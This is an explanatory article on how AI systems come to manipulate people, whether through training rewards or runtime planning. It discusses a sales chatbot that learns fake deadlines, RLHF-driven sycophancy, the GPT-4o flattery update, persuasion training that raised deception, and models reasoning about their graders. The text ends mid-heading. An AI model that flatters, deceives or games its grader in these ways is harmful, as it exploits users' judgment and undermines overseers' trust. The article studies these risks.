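# Manipulation learned in training versus manipulation planned at runtime

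## What is the difference between learned and planned persuasion?

Conversational AI systems influence people when they recommend products, argue about politics, ask for donations, or give advice on health and money. Some of this influence is manipulation, which can arise in two ways. A *learned persuader* manipulates because training favoured words that influence people, and it does not predict the effect of its words as it speaks. A *planning persuader* predicts how a person would react to several possible messages and sends the one with the best predicted result.

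Manipulation is influence that gets its result by exploiting or bypassing a person's judgment, often covertly. Philosophers dispute whether it also requires intent.

Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe as offering facts, reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. Accounts differ on what makes influence manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes exploiting weaknesses in how people judge, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that defining manipulation as "bypassing rationality" excludes some real cases and includes some innocent ones, such as believing what another person tells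 us without consciously reasoning about it. The definition is good enough for clear cases, like a salesperson who invents a deadline to frighten a customer.

### Policies, reward and language models

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that maps what a system has seen so far to what it does next. A chatbot's policy maps the conversation so far to the text it writes next. This policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's behaviour with a number called the reward, then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

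A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps that developers take next. First, they train the model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people would favor a reply. Third, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model towards replies that score higher.

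The last step works on whole replies. It pushes the model towards better ones without specifying the exact words, so a reply can score well in any way the reward model happens to reward. Lambert calls this signal a proxy at best for what developers want. The score also doesn't have to represent approval. A company could run the same steps with a reward model trained on sales, or on how far a reply shifts somebody's beliefs.

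### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described a more general form of the distinction between learned and planned responses in the essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). Direct optimization, or runtime planning, means working out the best response to a situation when it arises, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. Amortized optimization means doing that work beforehand, in training. Training produces a function that maps situations directly to responses, and the system only has to apply it at runtime.

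Write $x$ for the case at hand (a customer and the conversation so far), $a$ for an action (a message) and $r(a, x)$ for the reward that the message would bring in that case. A planner solves a fresh problem for every case:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \; r(a, x)$$

In words: of all the messages available, choose the one with the highest predicted reward for this customer. An amortized system solves one big problem, once, during training:

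$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, r(\pi_\theta(x), x) \,\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, which are set to the values $\theta^*$ whose messages earn the highest reward on average over $D$, the range of cases that training covers. From then on, the system just computes $a = \pi_{\theta^*}(x)$.

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives these formulas for problems of this kind, but with the opposite sign. Both formulas contain $r$, but a planner uses it at runtime, while a learned persuader is trained with it beforehand. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it has no access to the objective after training. A learned persuader fits this description, and no part of it has to compute how likely a customer is to buy. A planner needs a *predicted* reward because it has to score messages it hasn't sent. Training can use the actual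 reward, by sending messages and recording who buys, so the whole process can work without a model of the customer.

A policy can also be trained without a reward, by copying good answers. Amos calls this regression-based learning. A chatbot that imitates transcripts of successful salespeople has learned this way, whereas one that tries out messages and keeps those that sell has learned from the objective. Millidge's equations describe the copying version, which matters for the safety claims below.

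The word "amortized" comes from spreading out a cost. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, applied it to statistical inference (working out likely causes from observations), where it means doing computation upfront so that a wide range of questions can be answered quickly later. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, looked for this in people. They told 146 participants about a hierarchy of army officers, each more likely to defect if his superior had, and asked them to guess who had defected. When participants answered a simple question before a harder one that contained it, their answers to the harder question correlated with their own earlier answers (a correlation of 0.28), as if they had stored the first result and reused it. The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. In a second experiment,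 people who could reuse an answer were also faster.

In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues then applied the idea to systems that act. They found that existing planning methods mostly optimize afresh for each case, while methods that learn a policy without a model of the world mostly amortize. Amortizing is faster. In one image-modelling task that Amos timed, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to match solutions that took 8 seconds to compute from scratch. But amortized answers are generally worse estimates, as Millidge points out in the thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). The amortization gap is the loss from using the learned function's answer when a fresh search would have found a better one for that case.

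### An invented example: the sales chatbot

Suppose a chatbot sells home alarms and meets two kinds of customer, anxious and sceptical, in equal numbers. It has two messages. The urgent one warns of burglaries nearby and adds a made-up deadline for the discount, while the evidence-based one gives test results and prices. They sell at these rates:

| | Anxious customer | Sceptical customer |
|---|---|---|
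| Urgent message | 60% | 10% |
| Evidence-based message | 30% | 40% |

A planner reads the customer's first few lines. If it judges that the customer is anxious, it compares 60% for the urgent message with 30% for the evidence and sends the urgent message. If it judges that the customer is a sceptic, the figures are 10% and 40%, so it sends the evidence.

Suppose a policy starts training with no preference between the messages. Let $p$ be the probability that it sends an anxious customer the urgent one. Its expected sales rate with anxious customers is $0.6p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.3p$. This rises with $p$, so training for more sales pushes $p$ up to 1. With sceptics, where $q$ is the probability of the urgent message, the rate is $0.1q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 - 0.3q$, so training pushes $q$ down to 0. The trained network sends the urgent message in response to worried phrasing and the evidence in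 response to pointed questions, without comparing the two messages' expected sales rates during the sale.

Both systems now sell to half of all customers, using the same words. Both give the anxious customer the fake deadline, so someone reading the transcripts could not tell which system planned the manipulation at runtime and which learned it in training.

The two come apart when the conditions change. If the network cannot tell anxious customers from sceptical ones, it has to send everybody the same message, and either message alone sells to only 35%. The missing 15 percentage points are an amortization gap. Or suppose word gets round that the deadline is fake, and urgency now sells to 5% of the anxious. A planner with up-to-date predictions switches to evidence immediately. The policy, if nothing in the conversation looks different, goes on sending the urgent message until someone retrains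 it. (A planner with stale predictions makes exactly the same mistake. Planning turns new knowledge into new messages without retraining, but the knowledge still has to come from somewhere.)

### Systems between the two poles

Real systems are rarely purely learned or purely planned. Amos uses the term "semi-amortized" for learned models that still use the objective while they run. This suggests a practical test for a persuader, which is whether anything scores the likely results while the system is choosing its words.

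A single pass through the network is at the learned end. It takes in the text so far and outputs probabilities for the next token. Even a plain reply takes many passes, and each pass takes the output of earlier ones as input, so a language model can store intermediate results in the text. Models that write out their reasoning before replying do this heavily. Millidge regards such written reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization, and it can be. If the model lists two messages in its reasoning, predicts how the customer would take each and picks one, it is planning, and the plan is visible in the text. But a model can also write several paragraphs of reasoning without considering the customer's reaction, and then the persuasive part of the reply comes from training alone.

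Best-of-n selection adds an explicit search. The policy writes $n$ candidate replies, a reward model scores them, and the system sends the winner:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(a_i, x)$$

A half-trained sales policy that still picks its message for anxious customers at random sells to 45% of them. If the policy instead generates four candidates and an accurate reward model selects the best, at least one candidate is urgent 15 times out of 16, and the sales rate rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that full training would reach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this method, called best-of-n, as a search for a high-reward output under the policy, and warns that a larger $n$ also makes it easier to find replies that exploit the reward model's errors. Best-of-n counts as planned persuasion if the reward model predicts this customer's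 reaction, but hardly counts if it predicts how much an average rater would like the prose.

A search done at runtime can be moved into training. Because best-of-$n$ takes $n$ times as much compute per reply, several research groups have trained policies to match its output with a single sample, work that *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) surveys briefly. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, distinguish the two approaches by when the search happens. Selecting among samples requires a search on every input, while fine-tuning does the search during training. A company can therefore record the replies a planning persuader chooses and train a learned persuader on them.

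Tree search is the method nearest to planning, because it looks several turns ahead. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) built GDP-Zero, a tree-search system, to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. ChatGPT proposes the next kind of move, writes the chatbot's line, and writes a reply the other person might give. The system scores each branch of this imagined conversation by how inclined the simulated person is to donate, which it estimates by appending the question "Would you like to make a donation?" and sampling several answers. It passes the score back up the branch, explores the promising moves further, and then makes the move that the search visited most.

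With 5 simulations per turn, ChatGPT as judge preferred the planned replies to its own unplanned ones 51% of the time, which is about chance. With 50 simulations it preferred them 59% of the time, but the running time grew from 18 seconds to 740. Yu and colleagues also had 40 people talk to the planner and 35 talk to plain ChatGPT. People rated the planner more convincing and *less* manipulative (2.3 against 3.0 for manipulativeness on a five-point scale). The groups are small and the model is old, but the result is a reason not to equate planning with manipulation, since a planner searches for whatever works and sometimes an honest argument works best.

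GDP-Zero also depends on learning throughout, since a trained network supplies both the moves worth considering and the guesses about how people react. This is normal for planners. According to a forum summary of Millidge's essay, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), learned networks start and prune the search in systems like the Go program AlphaGo, and search can produce better data for training the networks.

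Millidge and colleagues point out that a network could also learn to map a situation directly to a whole sequence of actions, which they call an amortized plan and compare to the fixed action patterns of animals. This possibility makes long conversations hard to interpret. A chatbot that chats warmly for ten minutes, mentions a shared worry and only then asks for money may be carrying out a strategy, or it may have learned that order of events as a unit, the way people learn a routine.

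### Why learned systems might be limited, and safer

Millidge drew the distinction because he expected the two kinds of system to differ in how dangerous they are. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour. A chess program that searches can become arbitrarily good with only the rules and a great deal of computation, while one that learns needs training on millions of games. An amortized system's abilities in an unfamiliar situation depend entirely on how well its network generalizes, and Millidge doubts that current networks generalize accurately very far from their training data.

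Millidge concludes from this that amortized systems are probably safer. They are less likely to gain abilities suddenly from very little new data. Developers could, at least in theory, predict before release how a system will behave in new situations, and that behaviour should stay close to what it did before. If harmful behaviour has little weight in the training data, more computation should even help, because the network then copies the data more faithfully. Millidge says he is highly uncertain about all of this, and he expects advanced AI to be a hybrid, though mostly amortized.

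Commenters on the essay raised objections, and two of them seem to bear directly on persuasion. One is that modelling a set of data does not make a system benign, so the argument only moves the problem into the data. The other concerns where the data come from. In reinforcement learning, developers spend extra computation mostly on letting the system try more things, and whatever harmful solutions a planner would have found can turn up among those trials and get reinforced. The sales policy shows how. Nobody gave it examples of fake deadlines working on anxious people; it sent some, and they sold. So the claim that training data bound a learned system is strongest for systems that copy human examples. For systems that learn from reward, the bound is whatever training happened to try, and on whom. (A separate worry is that training might build a planner inside the network, in which case "learned"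 would be the wrong label.)

Planners may also not get the full benefit of being unbounded when the task is talking to people. Millidge himself says that direct optimization struggles when there are very many possible actions, outcomes are partly random and much of the situation is hidden, all of which are true of conversation. Small prediction errors also grow quickly as a plan gets longer. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem because one unlikely simulated reply could spoil everything the search built on it. GDP-Zero therefore generates new replies each time it revisits a branch.

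Millidge was writing about AI in general and did not specifically address how well a learned persuader should do compared with a planning one. His claims can be tested in three respects: strength (how far the words move people), targeting (how well the influence fits the individual), and adaptation (how well it changes with the person's replies and with situations that training did not cover). The results could easily differ across the three. A message that works on nearly everyone requires no knowledge of the listener, so training might find a very strong one without any planning. If the limit affects learned persuasion at all, it should affect how well the persuader adapts to new situations.

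## How can training produce manipulation that nothing planned?

The alarm-selling policy learned to invent deadlines because it sent a few messages with invented deadlines and those messages led to sales. The same can happen wherever a model's replies vary by chance and training reinforces the ones people react to well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's reinforcement learning in almost the same terms.

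### The update for two replies

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. The chatbot can flatter the user by praising the plan, or it can be candid about the flaw. Users approve of flattery 80% of the time and of candour 50% of the time. At the start of training, the chatbot flatters in 5% of cases.

A network doesn't store these probabilities directly. It computes numbers called logits and converts them into probabilities. With only two replies, one logit $z$ is enough, and the probability $p$ of flattery is

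$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of about −2.94 gives the starting 5%. The chatbot now picks a reply at random according to these probabilities, and the user approves ($R = 1$) or doesn't ($R = 0$). The policy-gradient rule, the basic update in this kind of reinforcement learning, changes the logit by

$$\Delta z = \eta \,(R - b)\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z}$$

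Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the steps), $b$ is a baseline such as the average score so far, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the reply it sent. The last factor is the direction to move $z$ to make that reply more likely. It equals $1-p$ for flattery and $-p$ for candour. The rule makes a reply more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

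Any single update is mostly noise. At the start, one approved piece of flattery raises the logit by about 0.46 per unit of learning rate, and one disapproved piece lowers it by about 0.49. To find the average push, weight each reply by how often the policy sends it. If $r_F$ and $r_C$ are the approval rates of flattery and candour, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \eta\big[\,p(1-p)(r_F - b) - (1-p)\,p\,(r_C - b)\,\big] = \eta\, p(1-p)(r_F - r_C)$$

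The baseline cancels. With the numbers above, the push is $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.3$, or about 0.014 per unit of learning rate.

The push toward flattery starts small but grows. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the push reaches 0.075, about five times its starting value. With a learning rate of 1, flattery takes about 39 average updates to go from 5% to 10% of replies, and only about 45 more to go from 10% to 50%. The policy learns about flattery only from the flattering replies it sends, which at first are one in twenty, so training gets more evidence that flattery works as those replies become more common. Past 50% the push weakens again, because candid replies are now the rare ones. A developer who checked the model after the first few dozen updates might see little to worry about.

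Real models have far more than two possible replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version for two groups of replies, those that endorse a user's false belief (sycophancy) and those that correct it. When optimization is weak, the change in sycophancy is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two groups' average rewards, where $p$ is the probability that the model endorses the belief. If the model almost never does so, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and training barely changes its sycophancy. Under strong optimization, the difference in average rewards may not predict the change, because a few sycophantic replies with extremely high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones.

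Training against a reward model can also reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers used best-of-n selection, sycophancy rose with n on those questions and fell on the others. This kind of training therefore amplifies whichever kind of reply scores higher, which on most of these questions was correction.

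The bias in the scores comes from the raters, who may prefer a reply that feels supportive or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button.

### Does the policy need approval as a goal?

In the derivation, approval appears only in the training program, where it sets the size and direction of each step. The network never receives $R$ as an input. It needs only $z$, a number that past approval raised, to choose a reply. The network may well represent what users like, since that could help it tell one kind of user from another, but the update doesn't require it to.

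In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent. An AI system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning, as it acts, about how the behaviour affects some objective. The flattering policy has the incentive without the intent. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because training may be too short or the data too limited for the system to find it. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice.

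A policy doesn't need a goal to manipulate, but it may still have one. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and supply it, since this strategy earns reward on almost any task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning is the main cause of such reward-seeking, and describes a test on four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. If the hypothesis is right, later checkpoints should be more sensitive to what they believe about their grader. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the model reasoned about its grader more as the same run went on. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when reward-seeking emerges, and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes it more likely. If so, a chatbot trained on one narrow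 task, such as selling alarms, is a better candidate for manipulation without a goal than a general assistant trained on thousands of tasks.

### Precedents in biology

Evolution produced deception without planning long before machine learning did. Some orchids imitate the look and scent of a female bee or wasp. Males try to mate with the flower, pick up pollen and carry it to the next one. Plants whose flowers attracted more males left more offspring, so the mimicry evolved without any orchid having a model of what a wasp wants. In *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?* (1978), the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animal signals in general evolve because they change other animals' behaviour to the signaller's benefit, not because they inform.

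Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the similarity to reinforcement learning is mathematical. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in a reply (say, 1 if it flatters and 0 if it doesn't), and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies that reply's probability. Then the change in the average level $T$ of the trait is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

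This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. The trait becomes more common if training makes the replies that contain it more likely. The equation accounts for changes after they happen, so it can't forecast how a whole training run will go.

Training can also reinforce a trait that goes together with reward, whatever the reason for the link. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint that someone else had suggested a particular answer. Only correct answers earned reward. Models whose training hints were right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Models whose hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or who had no hints, were hardly affected by wrong ones. Presumably, copying a mostly reliable hint was an easier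 way to be right than doing the sum. Giving in to a suggestion is much milder than manipulating somebody, but the result shows that training can reinforce a bad habit even when the reward measures exactly what the developers want.

The analogy with evolution is weaker for those being deceived, because wasps adapt to orchids over many generations, while a customer can find out within a day that a deadline was fake.

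### Competing for simulated customers, voters and users

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models are trained to win over an audience. In three simulated competitions, a model wrote sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the model in all three to stay faithful to the source.

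For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the message that the majority rejected and trains the model to imitate the other. *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict the simulated people's thoughts.

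The researchers applied both methods to two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and let each trained model compete against its untrained version on new items. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference. Another OpenAI model, gpt-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, which gave the larger gains on average:

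| Competition and harm | Model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Share of messages with the harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
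| Social media: disinformation | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign speeches also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Some changes were subtle. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou lead with more dramatic figures, such as 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Both of those figures come from one run, Qwen's on social media, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. But the headline pair for sales (6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing) combines two training runs, and so does the pair for elections (4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation). In the matched runs, success and deception are only loosely linked. Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained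 almost no sales, and Llama won more engagement while spreading less disinformation. The "disinformation" check is also crude, because it flags any number missing from the source text, even if the number is true.

The simulated audience differed from a real one in several important ways. The personas were short biographies, some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The simulated people had to choose one of the two messages and couldn't reject both. They also couldn't check claims and never discovered that a product wasn't as described. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

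The choice of audience also affected the results. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and place of residence), the gains in win rate persisted. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average across models and methods. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%, whereas it had risen by 22% with the first audience.

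The researchers also checked one result with people by showing 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, almost exactly the rate predicted from the simulation. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, at least for sales, but it doesn't show whether the extra deception caused the gain.

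The experiment shows that selecting for winning messages was enough to increase deception, even though nobody asked for it and the models were instructed to stay truthful. It does not show that the trained models worked without a plan, because they wrote down some thoughts before each message and the training reinforced those thoughts along with the winning message. Text feedback also teaches the model to predict how an audience will react, which a persuader needs to know in order to plan. Testing whether the written thoughts matter would require repeating the training without them.

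### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version tried to please users by flattering them, and also by validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. By April 27, the company had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

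The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

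The two-reply example can show how this might happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.1 lower than a candid one on the primary signal, but 0.3 higher on thumbs. (These numbers are invented.) If thumbs make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the gap in favour of flattery is

$$-0.1(1-w) + 0.3w = 0.4w - 0.1$$

When thumbs ratings make up 20% of the reward, the gap is −0.02 and training slowly removes flattery. At 30%, the gap is +0.02 and training slowly adds it. A modest change in the reward weights can therefore reverse the model's drift, and several changes that each look harmless can together do the same.

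OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the sycophancy. None of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. But such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and the like, so they reward the same agreeableness as the training signal did. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

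The episode is incomplete evidence about the mechanism. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits experiments in which Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on simulated user feedback and the models became manipulative. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was working out how to earn a thumbs-up.

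### Learning to persuade by copying

A policy can also learn persuasion from examples. Millidge's argument about the limits of training data should be strongest in this case, because the developers can read the examples before training on them.

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on harmless persuasion would start to persuade people without being asked. The researchers took a dataset of claims and supporting arguments collected by Anthropic and removed every argument written to deceive, which left about 1,000 arguments, all on benign topics. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to respond to each claim with its argument. Then they had the model talk to simulated users who doubted some claim, without telling it to persuade anyone. Another language model judged whether the fine-tuned model's first reply argued for the claim.

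The share of replies that did so rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 25% to 33% on claims in favour of undermining human control of AI. It rose from 0% to 4% on claims that nearly everyone would call harmful, such as that one should kidnap somebody's relative. It hardly changed on controversial topics (78% to 77%), and it was already 91% on benign facts.

Fine-tuning seems to have been essential to the increase in persuasion attempts. Chang and colleagues also tried steering the original model, which means adding a pattern associated with some trait to its internal activity while it runs. Steering toward evil, sycophancy, hallucination or persuasion itself did not reliably increase persuasion attempts. Fine-tuning the model on examples of an "evil" character had a much larger effect than fine-tuning it on the harmless arguments, raising attempts on the clearly harmful claims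 from 0% to 82%.

One simple explanation is that the model learned a general habit of arguing for any claim it was given, and applied it to claims it had never seen in training. If so, a developer who read every training example would have found nothing objectionable and might still not have foreseen the result. The result weakens the claim that training data limit what a learned persuader will do, but only slightly so far, because it comes from one small model and one dataset, and no humans checked the judge's verdicts. The test also counts attempts rather than successes, so an argument for kidnapping would count even if it convinced nobody.

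In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured success at persuasion, using arguments from the same Anthropic dataset. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in three stages. The first used text from conspiracy websites, mainly because the model had refused to write persuasively without it. The second taught it to imitate the persuasive arguments. In the third, *preference optimization*, it trained on pairs of arguments for the same claim and learned to favour the one that had changed readers' minds more.

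The researchers randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to read texts from one of these three versions, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. Each person read about ten political issues and gave an opinion before and after each text. These were the average shifts:

| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Conspiracy training | 0.103 |
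| Conspiracy training, then imitation of persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then preference optimization | 0.185 |

Imitating persuasive arguments increased the shift by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added 0.03 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Training on people's reactions could still make models more persuasive, despite this result. Preference optimization used a fixed set of arguments, which the model had already imitated in the second stage. Unlike the flattering chatbot, the model never got to try new arguments and learn which ones worked. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned most of what it could from the data by imitation.

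The gain from imitation was found in a model that had already been through conspiracy training, and its size depended on what people believed beforehand. The study wasn't preregistered, and it measured opinions immediately after reading, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. It is also odd that GPT-4 didn't beat a neutral text, since it was told to persuade and given information about each reader. The texts were static, so the models couldn't react to replies. Even so, copying persuasive arguments was enough to make a small model measurably better at changing people's minds.

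## How persuasive can a system be without planning around its target?

A chatbot in a live conversation can ask what a person thinks and choose its next argument accordingly, which the models that wrote static texts for Dalmiere and colleagues could not do. It can also make a good general case regardless of what the person says. Either approach might persuade, so to tell them apart, researchers need a test that a persuader can reliably pass only by working out what the other person knows and wants.

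Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves the marble to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Language models can often answer such questions, but a simple rule ("people look for things where they last saw them") gives the right answer without understanding that Sally's belief causes her behaviour.

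*Planning theory of mind* is a kind of runtime planning that uses a causal model of someone's beliefs and desires to choose actions that will change them. Someone who wants a friend to go vegan might find out whether the friend cares about animals or has no time to cook, predict which argument would change his mind, and make that argument.

Most persuasion studies can't show whether a persuader planned around its target, because they compare people's opinions before and after a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) points out that this comparison establishes that persuasion occurred, but not how beliefs changed along the way. Moore, Cooper and colleagues add in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) that a model in an open-ended conversation can succeed with memorized arguments, standard rhetoric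 or facts that happen to be new to the listener. They therefore controlled what the persuader knew about its target.

### The MindGames experiments

In the game MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three attributes. For AI policy, these are safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, while the target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes.

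The researchers chose the four missing facts so that the target starts out favouring a proposal other than the persuader's. Two of the facts would win the target over to the persuader's proposal, but adding the other two would make it prefer the third proposal, so a persuader who discloses everything loses. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target, which likes safety, speed and trust, prefers C. Telling the target that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety makes it choose A. Adding that B increases speed and trust makes it choose B instead.

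In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes. In the hidden condition, it has to find out by asking.

The target in the first experiment was a "rational bot", a program that always picks the best proposal given its preferences and the facts it has. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers anything, and rhetoric has no effect on it. Luck doesn't help much either. If a persuader discloses $n$ facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

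$$P_{\text{win}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n \left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

Here $(7/9)^n$ is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that both helpful facts then turn up among the other seven. The result peaks at 7.5%, when $n = 6$.

In the second experiment, people played the target. They received assigned preferences and earned a dollar for choosing the best option according to those preferences. In the third, people acted on their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The AI persuader throughout was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. These are the results, with o3's figure before the human persuaders' figure in each cell:

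| Target and condition | Success (o3 / humans) | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot, hidden | 6% / 29% | 4.7 / 6.1 | 5.3 / 2.5 | about 200 each |
| Rational bot, revealed | 65% / 22% | 3.3 / 3.4 | 4.0 / 2.4 | about 200 each |
| People in role play, hidden | 51% / 34% | 0.4 / 1.6 | 4.4 / 1.9 | 43 / 44 |
| People in role play, revealed | 66% / 35% | 2.2 / 1.4 | 3.7 / 1.7 | 35 / 62 |
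| People's own preferences, hidden | 43% / 37% | 0.6 / 1.3 | 5.1 / 2.6 | 23 / 57 |
| People's own preferences, revealed | 94% / 54% | 1.1 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 1.8 | 18 / 48 |

Against the bot with hidden preferences, o3 did no better than a persuader who disclosed facts at random. In one transcript, o3 opened by saying its proposal would speed up AI development and raise public trust, both of which the bot disliked. It didn't ask about the bot's preferences until its fourth message. Human persuaders asked more questions and disclosed less, but their results still varied widely, with some winning every game they played and others winning none.

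The pattern changed with human targets. o3 succeeded more often than human persuaders in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions.

The samples behind these comparisons are small. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the assigned or estimated preferences. In the third experiment this removed more than 70% of o3's completed games, and the 94% is 17 of 18 games. When the researchers relaxed this rule, o3's lead with hidden preferences became significant in the third experiment too, but o3 no longer did significantly better in the revealed condition than in the hidden one. So it isn't clear how much o3 gained from a description of the person it was talking to.

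### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

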